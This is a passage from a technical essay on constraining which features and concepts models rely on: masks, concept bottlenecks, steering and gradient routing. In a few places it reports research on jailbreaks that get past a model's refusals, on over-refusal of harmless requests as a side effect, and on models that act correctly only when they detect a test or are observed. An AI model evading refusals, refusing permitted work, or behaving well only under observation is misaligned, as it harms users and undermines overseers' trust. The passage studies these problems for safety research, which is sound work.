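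err(best model within τ − ε) + 2Rₙ(all models within τ + ε) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n).

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on n examples. The margin ε covers the uncertainty from checking the constraint on only k examples, and it shrinks as k grows.

A constraint lowers the middle term by ruling out models that could have fitted noise. If it also rules out all the accurate models, the first term rises. A constraint therefore reduces the number of labels needed when it removes many models but keeps an accurate one. For a linear model in many dimensions, knowing the right direction to within a small angle τ multiplies the complexity bound by roughly τ. For a network with one hidden layer of m units and total output weight at most B, the constraint improves on the standard bound only if τ is below 2B/3m, so a vague constraint on a wide network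 may not improve the bound.

The theorem assumes that future data come from the same distribution as the training data. With enough labels, ordinary training already finds an accurate model for that distribution, so the benefit of a constraint shrinks to zero. But on perfectly confounded films, a model that reads only the drain is accurate too. Under the theorem, the mask would have no value once the hospital had enough films, even though it might be all that protects untreated patients. The theorem therefore concerns practicality and has little bearing on control over generalization.

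### The same idea in fairness

Lawmakers and lenders tried to restrict which input features may count before machine-learning researchers did. The simplest rule is to leave a protected attribute, such as race, out of the inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus et al., 2017) calls this "fairness through unawareness" and shows that leaving the attribute out can make a fair prediction unfair.

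In their car insurance example, aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one group also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. A is group membership, U is aggressiveness, X = A + U is the preference for red, and accident risk is assumed to equal U. An insurer who sees only X will charge members of the group more than equally careful drivers outside it. The insurer needs A, which the simple rule removes, to compute U = X − A and charge each driver fairly, for aggressiveness alone.

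Counterfactual fairness instead requires the prediction for a person to have the same distribution in the actual world and in a world where that person belonged to another group:

P(Ŷ_{A←a} = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′} = y | X = x, A = a).

To evaluate the right-hand side, one infers the person's background factors from the known facts, sets A to a′, recalculates everything that A affects, and runs the predictor again. Changing the group may therefore change the car's colour. Any predictor that uses only factors unaffected by A satisfies the definition.

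Kusner and colleagues applied this to predicting first-year grades, using a survey of 21,790 American law students. The prediction error was 0.873 with all features and 0.894 without race and sex. Their two counterfactually fair predictors were less accurate, with errors of 0.929 and 0.918. For one of them, they assumed that a hidden quantity called knowledge, independent of race and sex, affects test scores and grades.

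Such assumptions are the main difficulty. Infinitely many sets of causal equations fit the same data, and even experiments on every variable generally cannot distinguish them. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider. An X-ray mask avoids these problems because it requires much weaker assumptions, but it misses anything that accompanies the drain.

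### What a mask can miss

Suppose that a metal clip holds every drain in place and shows up on the film. Let x₃ be 1 if the clip is visible, so that x₃ always equals x₂ in training. The developers know about the drain but have not thought of the clip. Their loss is

(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ − 1)² + λw₂².

Starting from zero, w₁ and w₃ receive identical updates and stay equal, while the penalty pushes w₂ back to zero. Training ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5). An untreated collapse and a healthy lung with the drain and clip still in place both score 0.5. The developers have removed the drain from the model's reasons, but the model fails exactly as it did with two features and no penalty. With m unmarked copies of the drain, the weight on the lung ends at 1/(m + 1). Amazon would have had the same proxy problem if it had only removed names from job applications.

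The penalty can even make some patients worse off. Without it, all three weights would end at one third, and a patient with a collapsed lung and a drain but no clip would score 0.67. The penalty lowers this score to 0.5 because the drain, though a bad reason, no longer helps offset the missing clip.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) found this pattern in photographs of land and water birds, where both the background and a watermark usually predicted the bird's type. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%. Swapping backgrounds at random during training raised it to 93.4%, but accuracy on pictures where only the watermark misled fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In pictures of cats and dogs with eight planted shortcuts, covering four of them cut accuracy by 42.4 points on the groups where only the other four misled.

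Redundant shortcuts are also hard to find. When Alavi changed one of the eight shortcuts at a time, the others usually kept the verdict the same. Checking only the verdict revealed no shortcuts in three of five runs, while checking the score revealed all eight.

One reasonable reply is that developers don't have to find every shortcut. Alavi proves, for a simplified linear model, that covering more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, and that the model classifies every group correctly once the intended feature outweighs all the uncovered shortcuts combined. Another is that the network can help with the search. Ross and colleagues trained a model, masked whatever it relied on most, trained another, and repeated this to get several models for an expert to choose from. The expert still has to recognize which models rely on good reasons, but doesn't have to anticipate every shortcut.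 On Decoy MNIST, one repetition recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares, although some later models used them again.

Neither reply addresses the fact that a network can rely on a feature even when its slope with respect to that feature is zero. Suppose a network's output jumps from 0 to 1 as x₂ passes 0.5 and is flat everywhere else. The data contain only x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where the slope is zero, so the penalty is zero even though the network relies entirely on the drain. This would be circumvention, and a developer who checked only the slopes would miss it. Removing the whole drain and running the network again would reveal it.

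### Reasons that are not regions

Many of the reasons developers care about aren't located in any particular part of the input. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their masks cannot express the instruction that colour is irrelevant, because colour is in every pixel. The problem is worse in language. Suppose developers want to stop sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts. They could mark the sentence in which the user gives an opinion, but that sentence may contain evidence the model needs. Marking the word "yes" wouldn't help either, because "yes" is the right answer when the user is right. Agreement is a relation between the user's opinion and the model's answer, so developers cannot identify it by marking a single word.

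Even a well-chosen region of the input doesn't determine how the model uses it. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor sees only those words. The highlight correctly identifies the predictor's input, and a reader will naturally take it as the reason for the answer. But suppose a film review mentions Iran and calls the film disappointingly short. If "Iran" goes with negative reviews in the training data, the selector can respond to that word by highlighting "disappointingly", which leads the predictor to the expected negative answer. The reader sees a reasonable basis for the answer and can't tell that "Iran" determined it.

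The positions of the highlighted words can also encode the model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to guess such models' decisions from these positions alone, without seeing the words. On a news task with four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. Nothing in the method stops the predictors from using the positions, though this result doesn't prove that they did. A mask that leaves only the lung visible has the same weakness, since the brightness of the lung might reveal which hospital's scanner took the film.

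### From masks to edited prompts

In recent work on language models, developers mostly edit the input instead of using a mask. They change something that shouldn't matter and train the model to respond as if they hadn't. The feature they rule out can then be as broad as an opinion or a writing style, and they don't have to identify the words that express it.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether a reward model could learn to disregard the phrase "Yes, you are right." after it was planted in training data so that it correlated with correct answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) ran a similar test and found that the standard reward model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, particularly when much of the data contained the phrase.

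*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) specifies which features may count through pairs of answers. In some pairs, the answers differ mainly in one quality that should count. In others, two answers to one question are placed under an unrelated question and labeled a tie. If only one of the tied answers has bullet points, the reward model learns not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal information inside the reward model, and reports that the average reward for preferred mathematics answers hardly varied with their length (a standard deviation of 0.03). Length had apparently stopped affecting the reward, but this result doesn't show what the model used instead.

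Consistency training applies the idea to the language model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) first had a model answer a plain question. They then added a cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to still give its original answer. They also tried training the model to match its activations on the two prompts, which constrains the network's internal state instead of its text. Both methods reduced sycophancy about equally.

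The team treated jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals, in the same way. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on outputs cut the jailbreak success rate in one test from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also refused many more harmless requests that looked harmful. The method still requires people to choose the cues, and it needs the model's original answers to be good. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extended the method to attention patterns and to other kinds of attack, including repeated hostile messages. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) also treats a jailbreak as a failure of invariance, because the harmful intent stays the same while the wording changes.

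Irpan and colleagues worried that models might learn to ignore too much, and a later comparison suggests that they do. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models with four versions of the method. All four made the models less likely to follow hints that named a wrong answer, but they reduced the influence of hints that named the right answer by about as much. On questions the models got wrong unaided, the difference between the two reductions ranged from −2 to 7 percentage points.

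The effect also depended on the hint's position. Every training hint came before the question. In the Llama model, matching activations removed 82% of harmful hint-following when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them, although the hints had similar initial strength. Varying the hints' positions during training extended the effect to more positions, but on Llama it halved the effect for hints placed first.

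A model that ignores every hint satisfies the constraint perfectly, so the models learned roughly what the developers had specified, and it would be unfair to call their lack of selectivity a failure of training. But "the user's opinion may not count" is a poor substitute for "the user's opinion counts as far as the user is likely to be right". Gupta and colleagues tried to get closer to the second rule by choosing training answers that depended on whether the hint was correct, but this mostly weakened the whole effect. They point to a more promising experiment with reinforcement learning, in which hints were right half the time and only correct answers earned reward. Those models still did well when the hint was right. Developers who use this method are scoring outcomes again, on examples chosen so that neither always following the hint nor always rejecting it is a good strategy.

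## Building named concepts into the model

A mask lists what a model may not use, so it misses anything the developers forgot to mark, such as the clip that held the drain in place. Developers can instead list what the model may use. For example, they can make a network compute its diagnosis from scores for a few findings that radiologists have named. If the clip isn't one of those findings, it should have no way to affect the diagnosis.

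Researchers call this design a concept bottleneck. Early versions, from around 2009, recognised faces and animals, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt the design with modern networks and closed most of the accuracy gap.

### From input to concepts to answer

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The concept predictor g turns an input x, such as an X-ray, into one score for each named concept. The label predictor f sees only those scores and turns them into an answer:

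ŷ = f(g(x)).

Developers can convert an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one unit per concept, then training each unit to match that concept's labels. Every training example therefore needs labels for all the concepts, c, as well as the answer, y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels and g learns to predict them. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
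- In sequential training, g comes first, and f then learns from g's predicted scores, so it can allow for their errors.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. A small λ lets the scores drift away from the concepts when that improves the answer, and at zero the model is an ordinary network.

They tried all three on two tasks. One was grading knee arthritis from 0 to 3 on X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. The other was identifying 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. For a third test, they cut the birds out and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training, and the team changed which species went with which background for testing.

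| Model | Knee grade (typical error) | Bird species (wrong) | Birds, changed backgrounds (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. The task was favourable because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised the error rate by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points.

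Koh and colleagues also worked out when concepts should save data in a simple linear model. With k concepts, d input features, and noise of variance σ_C² in the concepts and σ_Y² in the answer, the independent model's excess error, divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

(σ_Y² · k/d + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

when there are many examples. Ten concepts for 1,000 features, with a tenth as much noise in the concepts as in the answer, give a ratio of 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, the ratio rises to about 0.5. Concept labels are therefore worth most when there are few of them and experts agree on them.

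The background test provides evidence about control over generalization. The bottleneck models did better because species share concepts. Black wings appear on many species, each with its own background in training, so the background predicts wing colour poorly even where it predicts species perfectly. But the models still got nearly half the birds wrong, and their concept error was about 7%, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Pasting may have made the pictures harder to read, but the concept predictors had probably also learned to rely partly on the background.

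A concept predictor is itself a classifier trained on labels, so it can learn shortcuts too. If the named concept is the lung sign, and every film that shows it also shows a drain, g can come to rely partly on the drain, as the model with two weights did. The bottleneck helps only if the concept and the shortcut don't always occur together in the data. Koh and colleagues similarly say that their own result depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and use.

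### Correcting a concept by hand

Because the answer depends only on the concept scores, a user can change a score and see how the answer changes. A radiologist who notices that a "bone spur" is a flaw in the image can set that score to zero, and f recalculates the grade. If the grade changes, the model was relying on that concept. A network that predicts concepts alongside its answer doesn't allow this test, because changing its concept scores has no effect on the answer.

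Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the recorded true values. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when all ten were corrected, because its label predictor had learned from true values. It did slightly worse when none were corrected. Corrections also helped with the birds, although the simulation assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

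Correcting the concepts made one knee model slightly worse. It was a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, and its label predictor had learned to use scores that were far from the true concept values.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a collapse is large or small, and the only named concept is "collapse visible". In the training films, patients with large collapses have drains and patients with small ones don't. Joint training can lower the loss by teaching the concept predictor to output 0.9 when there is a drain and 0.7 when there isn't. Both scores mean "yes", so the concept predictor is right every time, but the label predictor can use the drain to judge size by calling anything above 0.8 a large collapse.

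A patient who arrives with a large, untreated collapse will get a score of 0.7, and the model will classify the collapse as small. A radiologist who checks the concept will see only that the model correctly detected a collapse. Correcting the score can also make the answer wrong. If a patient has a small collapse and the radiologist raises the score from 0.7 to its true value of 1, the answer changes from "small" to "large".

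This is leakage, in which information other than the named concepts reaches the answer through the bottleneck. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it as the accuracy a model should not be able to have:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy achievable from the true concepts, 0).

If half the collapses are large, a model that uses only the concept "collapse visible" can't be right more than 50% of the time. A model that is right 90% of the time therefore has a leakage of 40 points. Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a side channel, which is a path deliberately added for information outside the concept list, because these models can legitimately exceed the limit.

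A positive Λ shows leakage, but a Λ of zero doesn't rule it out. If the hospital added the size of the collapse to its concepts, the true concepts would determine the answer, so the limit would be 100% and Λ would be zero whatever the model did. The label predictor could still be using the difference between 0.9 and 0.7 to detect the drain.

Kalampalikis and colleagues address this problem with a more detailed specification. Developers draw a graph of which concepts may affect which answers, and the model has only those connections. In their clothing example, only the concept "tops" may affect the answer "T-shirt". This stops the model from using an unrelated concept to predict an answer, though a permitted concept can still carry extra information.

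### Why the usual design lets information through

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective. The concept loss requires each unit to contain enough information to predict its concept, but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the whole image and still meet this requirement.

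They add the missing requirement by minimising I(Z; X | C), the information that a unit Z carries about the input X once the concept C is known. For a yes-or-no concept, they do this by pulling the unit towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and adding random noise that masks small differences. In the hospital example, this would push the scores of 0.9 and 0.7 towards the same value.

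On MPI3D, a set of pictures of simple objects, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that did little to determine it. The usual bottleneck model was 99.9% accurate, which the concepts alone could not explain. Under the strictest version of the new requirement, accuracy fell to 24.9%, though the model still predicted the concepts perfectly. Nearly all of the original model's success had come from information outside the listed concepts. On bird photographs, where the concepts were more informative, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%.

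Enforcing a real bottleneck is harder on varied images. Almudévar and colleagues estimated how much a model's units reduce uncertainty about properties left off the list. That figure fell from 28.1% to zero on MPI3D, but only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of everyday photographs.

Some recent designs have no bottleneck at all. To avoid paying for concept labels, they take their concepts from models trained on images and text, and they often make both parts of the bottleneck linear. If W_c turns image features into concept scores and W_f turns the scores into answers, the output is W_f W_c times the features. The product of two matrices is a single matrix, so with enough concepts the model can compute whatever a linear classifier without concepts would. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this by using random strings of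 letters as concepts, and then terms from Roman law. Both models were more than 85% accurate on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The paper proposes making the concept predictor non-linear, after which accuracy does depend on the choice of concepts. However, the scores are still continuous numbers and can still leak information.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that developers should accept some leakage, because concept labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will require. A model restricted to an incomplete list of concepts will be inaccurate, and people won't use it.

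His main example is a bird classifier with just 22 named concepts. A strict, independently trained model, which used only those concepts, was 47.6% accurate. A hybrid model that added 500 unnamed units was 73.3% accurate. It predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model and improved more when a user corrected its concept predictions.

To get this result, he trained the hybrid to answer correctly when all its named concepts were set to their true values. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localization. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part contains all the useful information in the input that the concepts leave out. Localization means that a concept's contribution to the answer sits in the component that a correction changes.

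Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the hybrid and the strict model shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two strict models trained from different random seeds. So the hybrid seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the strict model does. But 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, and the hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy must have come mostly from the unnamed units.

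He accepts that leakage may help a model learn shortcuts, but sets this aside because all neural networks have the problem. That is reasonable when defending concept models as a tool for explanation. But his defence omits the most important case for developers who want to control a model's reasons, because an unnamed unit can encode a shortcut, such as a bird's background or a chest drain, as easily as a useful marking that nobody listed.

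### Correcting only some of the concepts

People who use these models will rarely check every concept. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, examines what happens when users correct only a few. It proves that his two conditions, localization and sufficiency, don't make corrections safe. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency almost exactly, correcting the concepts can increase the expected error by any amount.

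Suppose an unnamed unit switches on for X-rays where the concept score is usually wrong, and the label predictor has learned to reverse the score whenever that unit is on. The model gives the right answer. If a radiologist then corrects the score, the unit stays on and the label predictor reverses the corrected score, so the answer is now wrong. The correction has created a combination of inputs that never occurred in training.

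The team built 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 helped on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model did worse at some point than it had with no corrections. The problem was generally worse when the list left out more of what the task required.

Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any increase in the loss when one more concept is corrected. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average worst harm by 93%, with almost no change in accuracy. The share includes orders that increase the loss only slightly, so it overstates the remaining harm. Still, a radiologist who corrects a true mistake can't be sure the diagnosis will improve.

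### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

The largest test of the approach so far is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe training it on 1.35 trillion tokens, or word-pieces, with a concept layer just before the output.

No expert could label that much text, so the team had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to passages of text. They grouped these tags into more than 33,000 concepts, then trained a smaller model to label the whole training set. In a small study, people rated how well each concept's name fitted a list of typical words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

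The concept layer splits the network's final activations, h, into three parts:

h = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

The model learns the discovered concepts by itself, and they outnumber the named ones three to one. The residual is whatever remains. Since the output is a linear function of h, anyone can calculate exactly how much each part contributed to each word.

On average, the named and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the output, measured by the size of their contributions. This figure is weak evidence of how much the named concepts contribute alone, because the team trained the discovered ones to capture what the named ones miss. The team could have raised it to 100% by dropping the residual, but in smaller trials this reduced the model's capability too much.

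Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B performs within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It averaged 51.6 over seven benchmarks, while the averages of the six comparison models ranged from 48.2 to 67.3. The gap was wider after training to follow instructions, with Steerling-8B averaging 33.6 on another set of tests and the five comparison models averaging 45.4. Because the models also differ in data and computing power, these comparisons don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance. To isolate it, the team trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. Loss fell with added computing power at least as fast in the models that had the layer. Part of the reason is that the layer takes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model to only 4% in Steerling-8B.

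Users can also steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its activations. After the main training run, steering had no effect at any strength for about a third of the concepts, mostly rarer ones. For the others, steering made the concept more prominent than asking for it in the prompt did, but the text was worse. Further training that included steering improved the scores for both concept prominence and text quality.

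### How much control the named part gives

A side channel can bring the original problem back. Suppose the model outputs w₁c + w₂r, where c is a clean score for the lung sign and r is an unnamed unit that encodes the drain. On perfectly confounded films, training from zero splits the weight equally between them, and a penalty on w₂ again leaves only the lung sign. But here the developers don't need to know what r encodes, because they can penalise everything unnamed at once, including the clip.

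The model loses accuracy whenever the unnamed part contains something the task needs. The bird classifier with 22 concepts shows roughly how large the loss can be. Developers can reduce it by naming more concepts, which requires more labels, or by weakening the penalty, which gives them less control.

Steerling-8B's training puts some pressure of this kind on the residual by randomly leaving parts of it out. The discovered concepts have no such penalty, so information can move from the residual into them and remain unnamed. When the model is in use, the three parts add up to exactly the activations that entered the layer, so the layer separates the activations into parts but doesn't filter anything out as a bottleneck would.

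A breakdown of how much each named concept contributed to an output is still useful. If the named concepts push the model towards one answer by more than the unnamed part pushes it towards another, the unnamed part can't have decided the outcome. Developers could check this for each output and send those that fail to a person. But the check relies on each name fully describing its concept. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Removing the concept "gender" from such a model might therefore not stop it from using gender.

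## Constraining concepts in a trained model's internal representations

Steerling-8B learned its named concepts during training, from labels that another model wrote. Developers can also train a network in the ordinary way and then look for the concepts it has learned by itself. If an X-ray classifier already represents whether a chest drain is visible, developers can write their rule in terms of that representation. They don't have to mark the drain on every film or list every finding that the model may use.

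### The case for using learned concepts

McGrath argues in the Goodfire essay that developers should choose what a model learns from each training example. His example is a text that solves a maths problem in the style of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts to talk like a pirate. Ordinary training gives developers no way to keep the maths improvement without the pirate style.

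He separates the changes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Many of these directions correspond to things people can name. For each direction, he calculates how far the training gradient points along it and multiplies the result by how active the direction is. This gives a list of the concepts that the example would strengthen or weaken. For the pirate text, the list includes maths, pirate speech and transitional phrases that begin with "So". A developer, or a language model that applies written principles, could then decide which changes to keep.

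McGrath doesn't think this repeats the mistake that Sutton described, because the network still learns its own concepts, and people choose among them rather than writing their own knowledge into it. But he warns that simply deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the network learns another way to represent pirate speech. He lists concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering and gradient routing among the methods that influenced his approach.

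Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who helped develop concept ablation fine-tuning, argues on safety grounds for constraining a model's internals during training. Some requirements are hard to state in terms of behaviour. For example, developers may want a model to do the right thing for the right reasons, and not just because it has detected a test. A model that does so and one that doesn't can give identical answers in training while their internal activity differs. Nanda adds that all training optimises for some imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no reason in principle to allow this for behaviour but forbid it for internals. He leaves open whether constraining internals would do more good than harm in the most advanced models, since it could also make those internals less useful for auditing.

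He expects such constraints to work best when the training data allow another good solution. If a model can do well only by breaking the constraint, training will keep pushing it to do so. If an acceptable solution fits the data about as well, the constraint only has to make training favor that solution. In the model with two weights, (1, 0) fits the films as well as any other pair, so even a small penalty on the drain is enough.

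The main methods differ in what they constrain and when:

| Method | What it constrains | When |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | How strongly a concept is present in the activations | While the model is in use |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Which concepts further training can build on | During fine-tuning |
| Preventative steering | How much of an unwanted trait the weights have to learn | During fine-tuning |
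| Gradient routing | Which part of the network learns from which examples | During training, sometimes with deletion of a part afterwards |
| Expression penalty | How strongly a concept appears in outputs or activations | During training |
| Reliance penalty | How much the output changes with a concept | During training |

### Finding a concept and steering with it

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the basic technique into two steps. Reading finds where a network represents a concept, and control changes that representation to alter what the network does. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, read a concept such as truthfulness like this:

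1. They collect inputs that differ in the concept and ask the model how much of it each one contains.
2. They record the activations at the last token, just before the model answers.
3. They pair the inputs and subtract one set of activations from the other, which cancels much of what the two have in common.
4. They find the direction along which these differences vary most. This is the concept direction, v.

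Between 5 and 128 examples are typically enough. The dot product of v with a new activation then measures how much of the concept is present. To control the model, developers can add or subtract a multiple of v while it runs. They can also delete the concept by removing the part of the activation z that lies along v:

z′ = z − (z · v)v, for a v of length 1.

Zou and colleagues tried to make Llama 2 chat models more honest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The 13-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 35.9% of the time, and adding a fixed honesty direction raised this to 42.4%. Computing a new direction for each question, by pairing it with truthful and untruthful instructions, raised it to 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation. Fine-tuning a small set of extra weights to imitate this effect gave 47.5%, with almost no extra computation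 when the model is used.

A direction that predicts a concept accurately may be useless for controlling the model. Zou and colleagues compared ways to find a direction for how pleasant a situation is. Logistic regression gave the most accurate predictions, but steering with the direction it found barely changed what the model wrote. Developers therefore need to intervene on a direction before they base a rule on it, just as they would to tell whether a model relies on a concept or only encodes it.

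Deletion can also remove more than the target. Suppose a network represents the lung sign as the direction (1, 0) and the drain as (0.6, 0.8), so that the two partly overlap. Deleting the drain direction turns the lung sign into (0.64, −0.48), which is a fifth shorter, so the network also loses part of its evidence for the disease.

### Keeping concepts out of fine-tuning

Steering while the model is in use leaves its weights as they were. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, affects what the weights learn. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure. Developers first fine-tune the model normally and find the main directions in which its activations have changed. A person or another model reads the texts that activate each direction most and picks out the unwanted concepts. The developers then fine-tune with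 those directions deleted from the activations at a few layers:

h ← h − QQᵀh,

where h is an activation and the columns of Q span the unwanted directions. The deletion applies both when the model computes its answer and when the gradient passes back, so at those layers training can't lower the loss by using the concept. Afterwards, developers take the deletion out and the model runs normally.

This can stop fine-tuning from adding a bad reason, but it may not remove one that was already there. Suppose the model with two weights starts at (0, 0.6), and developers delete the drain's contribution during training. The loss is now (w₁ − 1)², so w₁ rises to 1, while w₂ receives no gradient and stays at 0.6. When the deletion ends, a healthy lung with a drain scores 0.6. As Fel and colleagues point out, the concept's weight in a linear readout keeps its initial value, so the deletion would have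 to be permanent.

Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds the unwanted concept to the activations during fine-tuning instead of removing it. Suppose the training texts score 10 on a cheerfulness scale and the model's own answers score 0. Ordinary fine-tuning would change the weights until the answers scored 10. If an added vector already supplies 8, the weights have to supply only 2, so the answers score roughly 2 once developers remove the vector. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) groups both methods as ways to "explain away" a concept.

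To find the vector, Riché and colleagues had a language model write five pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and the other for its opposite. The model they planned to fine-tune answered 50 questions under each instruction, ten times per question. They kept the pairs of answers that differed clearly in the trait and averaged the differences in activations. During fine-tuning, they multiplied this vector by five and added it to the activations at one layer, for every token.

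Preventative steering suits traits of the output, such as tone or harmfulness. It is less suitable for stopping a classifier from using a shortcut, because it adds the same vector for every input. If a linear classifier has an adjustable constant, training can cancel the vector by changing that constant, and Fel and colleagues show that the best weights are then the same as without the vector.

Riché and colleagues compared both methods in nine setups, each with training data that showed one wanted and one unwanted trait. In one setup, the training answers gave dangerous advice about extreme sports in French. The model was meant to learn to answer in French without developing emergent misalignment, in which it becomes harmful on unrelated topics. On average, preventative steering was among the best of the existing methods at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the unwanted one, and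 concept ablation was not. But results varied a lot between setups, and the confidence intervals were wide. The team also took its ablation directions from a different source than Casademunt and colleagues did, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the original method.

### Choosing where the network learns

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduces a method that lets developers choose which part of the network each kind of example can change. Developers multiply the gradient by a mask as it passes back through certain layers, usually with 1 for the parts that may learn from the example and 0 for the rest. The model still uses the whole network to compute its answer.

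In a simple test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then rebuild the pictures. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

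The team also trained a language model with 303 million parameters and routed only predictions of the word "California" to a single number in its activations. That number also became associated with "Oregon" and "Sacramento". Increasing this number made the model write about California.

They call this spread to related material "absorption". Training on the routed examples builds features in the chosen part of the network, and these features also help predict related examples. This leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the network gets a weaker training signal to learn the same thing.

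Absorption is useful when labels are incomplete. The team trained a small model on children's stories, routed stories about trees and forests to extra neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this method reduced the model's ability to predict such stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of training did, but it also made the model worse at predicting other stories. In a larger model, the team routed only 20 words related to virology. After deletion and a little general retraining, they tried to restore the lost ability by training on two hazardous biology texts. The model's loss on other texts of that kind was still 0.182 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.032 higher on ordinary text.

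Another experiment tested control over an agent's goals when developers could see only some of its behaviour. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost, and the team wanted it to reach the diamond. Only some squares were observed, and the agent could tell which. Ordinary training rewarded the agent for reaching either object, except a ghost on an observed square, so it learned to avoid ghosts on observed squares and to seek nearby ones elsewhere. With gradient routing, observed episodes trained one module to reach diamonds and another to reach ghosts, and the team then used only the diamond module. At 5% observation, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times as much observation.

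The grid is very simple, and the approach requires an agent that still behaves sensibly with one module switched off. Results also depend heavily on which examples developers route and where they route them. If the data are perfectly confounded, so that every film of a collapsed lung also shows a drain, routing whole films to different parts of the network can't separate the lung sign from the drain.

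### Penalties on expression and reliance

Reliance penalties can deal with such films because they act on concepts within an example. Fel and colleagues put them in one framework with rules about expression. In both cases the training loss is

L(θ) = R(θ) + λω(θ),

where R is the task loss and ω measures how far a model with weights θ breaks the rule.

For a rule about what a language model expresses, ω adds up a cost over the tokens of its answer:

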